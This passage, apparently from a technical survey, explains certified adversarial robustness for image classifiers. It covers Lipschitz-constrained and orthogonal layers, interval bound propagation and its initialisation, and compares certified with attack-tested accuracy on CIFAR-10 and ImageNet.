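A network can reduce the effect of a fixed perturbation budget without becoming more robust to real inputs, by rescaling its layers in the way Philipp and colleagues described for exploding gradients. If a hidden layer's outputs grow tenfold and the next layer's weights shrink to match, a perturbation of the same size has only a tenth of its former effect. Setting the budget relative to the size of the hidden signals prevents this. Attacks on the actual text can test whether robustness in the hidden layer carries over to real inputs, but not whether the shorter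 product made the gradients more stable. Testing that would require measuring the gradient's size and direction at different layers, which neither language-model study set out to do.

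## Training networks with guaranteed robustness

Adversarial training leaves open whether a stronger attack would succeed. Certified training aims for networks in which a calculation proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Two kinds of calculation are common, and both multiply one factor per layer. Lipschitz networks limit how far each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. If the product explodes, the guarantee becomes worthless, and the measures that prevent this can make ordinary signals and gradients vanish. (Randomised smoothing, a third approach, takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. It involves no product over layers, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.)

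### From the margin to a certified radius

Formally, the Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2 \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If one layer can stretch a distance by 2 and the next by 3, the two together can stretch it by at most 6. For a plain network $F$ with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_d$ this gives

$$\text{Lip}(F) \le \prod_{l=1}^{d} \|W_l\|,$$

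where $\|W_l\|$ is the largest singular value of $W_l$. ReLU and most other activation functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so they add nothing to the product.

A known Lipschitz constant turns the margin, the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one, into a guarantee. Let $v$ be the change in the logits that a perturbation $\delta$ causes, so $\|v\|_2 \le L\|\delta\|_2$. The gap between the correct class $y$ and a wrong class $j$ changes by $v_y - v_j$. This is the inner product of $v$ with a vector that has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt 2$, so the gap can shrink by at most $\sqrt 2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. The label cannot change while

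$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt 2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.6, it is 0.42, or 108/255, one of the radii papers usually report. Computing it takes a single forward pass. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget.

A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) compares two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 fell from 10.2 to zero within about 0.07 of the image, while a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

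For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' constants is too large to give a useful guarantee. Huang and colleagues' bound assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can. For thirty layers with He initialisation and a margin of 0.6, it would certify a radius of only about $10^{-14}$.

### Gradient attenuation

Designers can prevent the explosion by requiring every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The constant of the whole network is then at most 1 at any depth. But a layer that cannot stretch any distance cannot lengthen a gradient either. If $J$ is its Jacobian and $g$ the gradient at its output, then

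$$\|J^\top g\|_2 \le \|g\|_2,$$

so each layer either preserves the gradient's length or shrinks it. Suppose the largest singular value in every layer is 1 but a typical one is 0.5. Over twenty layers, a typical gradient shrinks to about one millionth of its length. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, call this gradient norm attenuation and credit an earlier paper by Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse with identifying it.

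Attenuation prevents useful certificates as well as effective training. In this example, a typical change in the image changes the logits about a million times less than the Lipschitz constant of 1 allows. An image whose nearest decision boundary is 0.42 away would have a margin of less than one millionth, and its certified radius would be equally tiny. Multiplying the logits by a million would not help, because it would raise the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

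### Orthogonal weights and sorting activations

Anil, Lucas and Grosse addressed this by making every layer preserve the gradient's length exactly. This requires each weight matrix to stay orthogonal throughout training, not only at initialisation.

The activation function also has to preserve length, which ReLU does not do. GroupSort, a replacement for ReLU, divides a layer's weighted sums into small groups and sorts each group. The version with groups of two, usually called MaxMin, turns $(-1, 3, 5, 2)$ into $(3, -1, 5, 2)$. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal.

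The absolute value function shows how much signal ReLU loses compared with MaxMin. A first layer with the weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt 2$ turns $x$ into the pair $(x, -x)/\sqrt 2$ without changing its length. MaxMin sorts the pair into $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt 2$, and a final layer with the weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt 2$ returns exactly $|x|$. With ReLU, one member of the pair becomes zero, and the best final layer with the same norm returns only $|x|/2$. Each such step in a deep ReLU network would halve the result again. However, Brau and colleagues report in their survey a 2025 proof that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any scalar function with the same constant even with ReLU, provided they have shortcuts.

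Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because making the small kernel orthogonal as a matrix does not make the convolution orthogonal. Li and colleagues build orthogonal convolutions from simple steps. In one dimension, each step splits the channels at every position into two perpendicular parts, leaves one part in place and moves the other to the neighbouring position. This preserves the signal's norm because no part is lost or duplicated. For images, the method alternates horizontal and vertical steps.

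A further problem in training these kernels is that the number of dimensions that stay in place is a whole number, so small updates cannot change it from 3 to 4. The possible kernels therefore form many separate regions, and gradient descent cannot leave the region where it starts. Li and colleagues proved that there are at least $2(n+1)^2$ regions for 2 × 2 kernels with $n$ channels, which is 8,450 for 64 channels. Their solution doubles the number of channels and always moves exactly half of the dimensions. A single region then contains an equivalent of every kernel the construction could produce with $n$ channels, but this requires four times as many parameters.

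### Signal decay in almost-orthogonal layers

Exact orthogonality takes a lot of computation, so some designs settle for layers that merely cannot stretch anything. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) take an unconstrained matrix $W$ and rescale its columns,

$$\bar W = W\,T^{-1/2}, \qquad T_{ii} = \sum_j \big|W^\top W\big|_{ij},$$

where $T$ is diagonal. SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), whose name comes from semidefinite programming, use a similar rescaling with extra learned factors.

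Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, show that the initial weight variance, which is usually chosen to control signal size, has no effect here, because doubling $W$ quadruples $T$ and leaves $\bar W$ unchanged. For normally distributed weights, the variance of each rescaled weight is at most $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of outputs. In a layer with as many inputs as outputs, followed by ReLU, the variance of the signal therefore falls by at least half, and after twenty such layers at most one millionth of it remains. The same calculation applies to the mean squared gradient.

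The limit of $1/d$ is loose because it ignores the off-diagonal entries of $W^\top W$. In a layer of 512 neurons, these entries make each $T_{ii}$ about 19 times the diagonal entry, so the variance would fall roughly 38-fold per layer. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin would only reduce this to about 19-fold.

Juston and colleagues also allow random biases, which keep the signal's variance above zero. But biases are the same for every image, so they cannot restore lost information about the input.

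The analysis covers plain networks, whereas SLL was designed with a shortcut. An ordinary shortcut would be dangerous in a Lipschitz network, because adding a branch with a constant of 1 to its input allows a constant of 2, or about a million over twenty blocks. A related design, the convex potential layer, subtracts the branch instead:

$$f(x) = x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top \sigma(Wx+b).$$

The layer's Jacobian is $I - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2} W^\top D W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes, each 0 or 1. The eigenvalues of $W^\top D W$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. The Jacobian therefore cannot lengthen any vector, and it leaves vectors unchanged in directions where the residual branch has zero slope. SLL has the same form with a different scaling, so its signal should decay much less than the analysis of plain networks suggests.

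Signal decay at initialisation also need not last. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) cites experimental evidence that AOL, SLL and convex potential layers all become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. The decay therefore mainly makes it harder to start training a deep plain network, and it evidently fades during training in the networks people have built.

### Block reflectors

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, obtain an exactly orthogonal matrix from a single formula. For a tall matrix $V$ with independent columns, they set

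$$W = I - 2P, \qquad P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

$P$ projects vectors onto the space that the columns of $V$ span, and projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so $W^2 = I - 4P + 4P^2 = I$. $W$ is also symmetric, so $W^\top W = I$. $W$ reverses the part of a vector inside that space and leaves the rest unchanged. One such layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. For example, a quarter turn requires two reflections in a row.

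Earlier orthogonal layers relied on series or iterations that were cut off early, so the resulting matrices could fail to be orthogonal. Lai and colleagues found that one such layer, LOT, did not converge to an orthogonal matrix from a standard random initialization even after 50 iterations, five times the recommended number. In the largest network they compared on CIFAR-100, LOT also took nearly five times as long to train as the block reflector layer.

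Orthogonal layers keep gradients from vanishing, but they do not by themselves produce large margins. Lai and colleagues argue that a small Lipschitz constant limits how complex a function the network can represent, so it cannot give every training image a large margin. In their experiments, no image had a margin above 2.0, even when the loss strongly rewarded larger ones. Their logit annealing loss therefore puts almost no weight on images that already have a comfortable margin. It multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p_y)^5$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class after an adjustment that demands a minimum margin. The factor is about 0.03 at $p_y = 0.5$ and 0.00001 at $p_y = 0.9$. In a small network on CIFAR-10, this loss raised certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9%.

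### LipNeXt: an exact product of one

Hu and colleagues avoid convolutions in their network, LipNeXt. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, assuming that the image wraps around at its edges. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels by one pixel, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged, so every slope is 1 or −1. All these steps preserve length, so in exact arithmetic the gradient stays the same size through any number of blocks.

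The training program keeps the matrices orthogonal by updating them through multiplication instead of addition,

$$X \leftarrow X \exp(A), \qquad A^\top = -A.$$

The exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation. Because updates are small, the program can approximate the exponential with the first few terms of its series. This leaves a small error, so the program resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

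These networks reach the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_2$ norm. BRONet is Lai and colleagues' block-reflector network.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | No | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
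| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and adding generated images largely removed the problem. As in adversarial training, data made more difference than architecture. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 by 12 points.

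On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion weights reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. BRONet reached 37.6% with 86 million weights, or 40.7% with generated images. At a radius of 1, a LipNeXt trained for that radius reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million weights.

Hu and colleagues also varied the depth of their networks on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, measuring certified accuracy at a radius of 1. With the width fixed, it rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128. Among networks with about a billion weights, those with 32 blocks did best. The 128-block networks evidently trained without trouble, but the extra depth no longer helped, as in Xiao and colleagues' 10,000-layer networks.

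### What the Lipschitz constraint costs

The constraint lowers clean accuracy, and the drop is larger when networks are trained for a larger radius. On ImageNet, the 2-billion-weight LipNeXt had a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Xie, Tan and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50, a far smaller network, reached 68.8%. On CIFAR-10 the gap is only about three points, with 92.7% for the best LipNeXt and 95.8% for Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained transformer. Among the networks trained without generated images, AOL has the best certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 but the lowest clean accuracy.

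The certificate also depends on accurate arithmetic. Estimates of a matrix's largest singular value often use the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a Lipschitz constant and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that exposed exploitable errors of this general kind. They also point out that LipNeXt trains in low precision, so its guarantee depends on rounding throughout the program. Small errors also multiply across layers. If each of 96 supposedly orthogonal matrices stretched vectors by 0.1%, the network's Lipschitz constant would be 1.10, and every reported radius would be 10% too large.

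### How interval widths explode

IBP starts with the range that the attacker allows for each pixel and works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer. In a layer $h = Wz + b$, the upper limit of each output uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. Subtracting the lower limits from the upper ones gives the widths,

$$\Delta_h = |W|\,\Delta_z,$$

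where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. If the final ranges show that the correct logit exceeds all the others, no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

Because $|W|$ has no minus signs, positive and negative contributions can't cancel. Suppose two neurons both copy an input between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The third neuron's output is always 0, but IBP treats the copies as independent and returns a range from −1 to 1, which is a correct but loose bound.

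With normally distributed weights of variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ inputs, the absolute weights in one row add up to about $n\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which is about 18 for $n = 512$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/512$. ReLU halves the interval widths on average by removing the negative part of each range, so each layer multiplies them by about 9. The interval bounds therefore explode, with widths growing by a factor of 3.6 billion over ten layers. Ordinary gradients vanish in the same network, because $\chi = 1/2$ and the mean squared gradient halves at every layer.

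Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, measured this growth in the widths of interval bounds in a seven-layer convolutional network. In its largest layer, with 32,768 inputs, the standard initialisation rules multiplied the widths by between 45 and 111. Shortcut connections don't prevent this growth, because the width of a sum is the sum of the widths. If a residual block's main branch keeps widths constant, adding the shortcut doubles them unless the designer halves the block's output.

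When the bounds are loose, the quickest way to lower the certified loss is to switch neurons off, because a ReLU whose whole input range is negative always outputs zero, so its output bounds have zero width. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training therefore makes many neurons permanently inactive. Earlier work reduced this problem by raising the perturbation budget from zero over hundreds or thousands of epochs, far more slowly than in adversarial training.

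### An initialisation that stabilises the bounds

Shi and colleagues chose the initial weights so that the average width stays constant. Setting the growth per layer to 1,

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n}.$$

Shi and colleagues added two penalties that operate while the budget rises. One applies when the average width in a layer is more than twice the width at the input. The other applies when active neurons contribute more than twice or less than half as much as inactive ones to the average or variance of the layer's signal. Both penalties fade to zero as the budget reaches its target. They also put batch normalisation after every layer except the last. Earlier networks had it after only some layers or not at all.

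For CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, training consisted of one pass without an attacker, 80 with a rising budget and 79 at the full budget. The best network had a certified accuracy of 35.0% and a clean accuracy of 48.9%. The best earlier method in the comparison reached a certified accuracy of 33.4%, but used 2,000 passes and about 20 times as much computation.

### Whether these weights make ordinary gradients vanish

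In a plain ReLU network without normalisation, they do. Stable gradients require a weight variance of $2/n$, while stable intervals require $2\pi/n^2$, so the two conditions agree only in a layer with about three inputs. At a width of 512, Shi and colleagues' initialisation gives

$$\chi = \frac{n\sigma^2}{2} = \frac{\pi}{n} \approx 0.006.$$

The gradient's length would shrink about 13-fold at every layer and by a factor of $10^{11}$ over ten layers. Interval widths would grow by the same factor with He initialisation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their weights also shrink the ordinary forward signal. In certified training, gradients also flow through the interval widths, where the matrices are $|W|$. The new initialisation keeps these gradients roughly constant across layers of equal size, but they carry information about how wide the intervals are and little about the image's class.

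Batch normalisation restores the ordinary signal because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the weights. Yang and colleagues' value of $\chi \approx 1.47$ for plain networks then applies, so the squared gradient grows about tenfold over six layers, which is harmless.

However, the same division also widens the intervals. Shi and colleagues compute the standard deviation from clean images, so it shrinks in proportion to the weights, as the interval widths do, and the division cancels the effect of weight size. Normalisation therefore restores the gradients but removes the initialisation's control over interval growth. For wide, fully connected layers of 512 neurons, the calculation behind Yang and colleagues' value implies that widths grow about 15-fold per layer at the first step, whatever the initial variance.

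Shi and colleagues expected normalisation to weaken the effect, but still measured tighter bounds early in training. In the first pass, the logarithm of the total widening was 11.6 with their initialisation and 16.3 without it. A few passes later, the difference had shrunk to less than 1. The Adam optimiser may explain the early advantage. Its first updates move each weight by about the learning rate, here 0.0005, but a typical initial weight in the largest layer is only 0.00008. A single update would therefore replace that layer's random weights with ones chosen to lower the certified loss.

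Removing components one at a time supports this account of normalisation. The table shows averages on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the 160-pass schedule:

| Batch normalisation | New initialisation | Penalties | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 42.6% | 30.1% |
| Full | No | No | 46.2% | 33.0% |
| Full | Yes | No | 45.4% | 32.4% |
| Full | No | Yes | 47.6% | 33.7% |
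| Full | Yes | Yes | 48.3% | 34.4% |

Without batch normalisation, the new initialisation and the penalties brought no benefit. Vanishing signals could explain this, but Shi and colleagues suggest that the network may instead satisfy the width penalty by making all its outputs smaller. Normalisation also reduced the share of neurons that were permanently inactive for a given image and budget, from 91% without it to 76% in the full method.

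Normalisation accounts for more of the improvement than the initialisation and the penalties combined. Plain IBP with full normalisation reached 33.0% in 160 passes, while the original method reached 31.6% in 3,200. The new initialisation helped only when combined with the penalties, although Shi and colleagues found it more useful in a deeper network, where the bounds explode further.

### Why depth and width loosen the bounds

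Exploding widths would not matter if the network's outputs really varied that much. The tightness of IBP is the ratio between the true range of an output and the range that IBP computes. For a linear network with normally distributed weights, it follows from the same averages. Multiplying $d$ matrices of width $n$ gives entries that are sums of positive and negative terms, which largely cancel, while the absolute values in IBP all add up. The ratio is about

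$$\left(\frac{\pi}{2n}\right)^{(d-1)/2}.$$

At a width of 512, the true range is 5.5% of the computed range with two layers and 0.3% with three. A smaller initial variance does not change these percentages, because $\sigma$ cancels. Shi and colleagues' initialisation therefore narrows the bounds, but the true range remains the same fraction of the computed one.

Yuhao Mao and colleagues proved in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) that, in deep linear networks at initialisation, IBP bounds become looser as depth and width increase. They also proved that IBP training tightens the bounds if the network is wide enough. The bounds are exact only when the signs of the weights meet strict conditions, which in effect prevent the contributions of different paths from cancelling. Ordinary networks rely on such cancellation, so requiring tight bounds limits the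 functions a network can represent. This would explain much of the loss in clean accuracy.

### Mixing intervals with attacks

Newer methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training. The certified loss overestimates the worst-case loss and the PGD loss underestimates it, so a mixture can be closer to the true value. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the two losses. SABR finds an adversarial example with PGD and passes only a small box around it through the network. A smaller box reduces all the interval widths by the same factor but leaves their growth per layer unchanged. SABR also multiplies the bounds by a constant below 1 before every activation, which slows this growth. Neither method's loss guarantees robustness, so a separate verification program has to check the finished network.

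Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that researchers have compared these methods badly. Every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report only one hand-tuned setting. Kaulen and colleagues automatically searched each method's settings, including warmup length, training budget and the strength of Shi and colleagues' penalties. They used the results to draw each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other network was better in one kind of accuracy without being worse in the other.

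Many of these networks beat the published ones in both respects, so the methods in earlier papers were evidently poorly tuned. In this comparison, recent progress was much smaller than reported, especially at large budgets. No method was best in every setting. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

Figures that Lai and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 support the same conclusion. Certified accuracy was 35.3% for both an IBP network and SABR, barely above the 35.0% that Shi and colleagues reached in 2021. SABR did have higher clean accuracy, at 52.0% compared with 48.9%.

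### Guarantees compared with attack-tested accuracy

Adversarially trained networks have much higher accuracy under attack than certified networks can guarantee at the same norm and budget. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, IBP methods guarantee about 35% accuracy, while adversarially trained networks range from 44% under AutoAttack for Mądry and colleagues' early network to 75% for the current record. Attacks give an upper limit on true robustness and certificates give a lower limit, so the real gap could be smaller.

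Attacking the certified networks shows how much of the gap comes from loose certificates. Lai and colleagues give both figures for several networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Norm and budget | Clean | Guaranteed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| SABR | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |
| SABR | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 79.5% | 62.6% | 65.8% |
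| BRONet, 37 million weights | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 81.1% | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| BRONet, 37 million weights | $\ell_2$, 72/255 | 81.1% | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| BRONet, 37 million weights | $\ell_2$, 108/255 | 81.1% | 40.4% | 62.6% |

For the IBP network, the certified and attack results differ by at most 0.1 points. The certificate is therefore almost exact, and a better verifier could not close the gap to adversarial training. The IBP network is less robust than the adversarially trained one, apparently because training for tight bounds restricted it so severely.

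BRONet's certificate is much looser. At 108/255, 22% of the test images resisted AutoAttack without a guarantee, and the share grows with the radius. AutoAttack may have missed adversarial examples for some of these images. The certificate must also allow for the steepest slope anywhere in the network, although the slope is that steep near few images. Even so, adversarial training still does better under attack. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 84.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255, for a network trained on generated images. The best LipNeXt, also trained on generated images, guarantees 55.8% accuracy at the smaller budget of 108/255.

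Guarantees for one norm transfer poorly to another. Changing every colour value by 2/255, the largest change allowed by an $\ell_\infty$ budget of that size, gives a Euclidean distance of 0.43, slightly more than 108/255. By this conversion, the larger BRONet, with 68 million weights, can guarantee at most 42.5% accuracy at that $\ell_\infty$ budget, while SABR guarantees 62.6%. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 2/255, however, BRONet is more accurate, at 68.8% compared with SABR's 65.8%. At 8/255, where the Euclidean distance is 1.74, BRONet's accuracy under attack falls to 21.0%, well below what the IBP networks guarantee.
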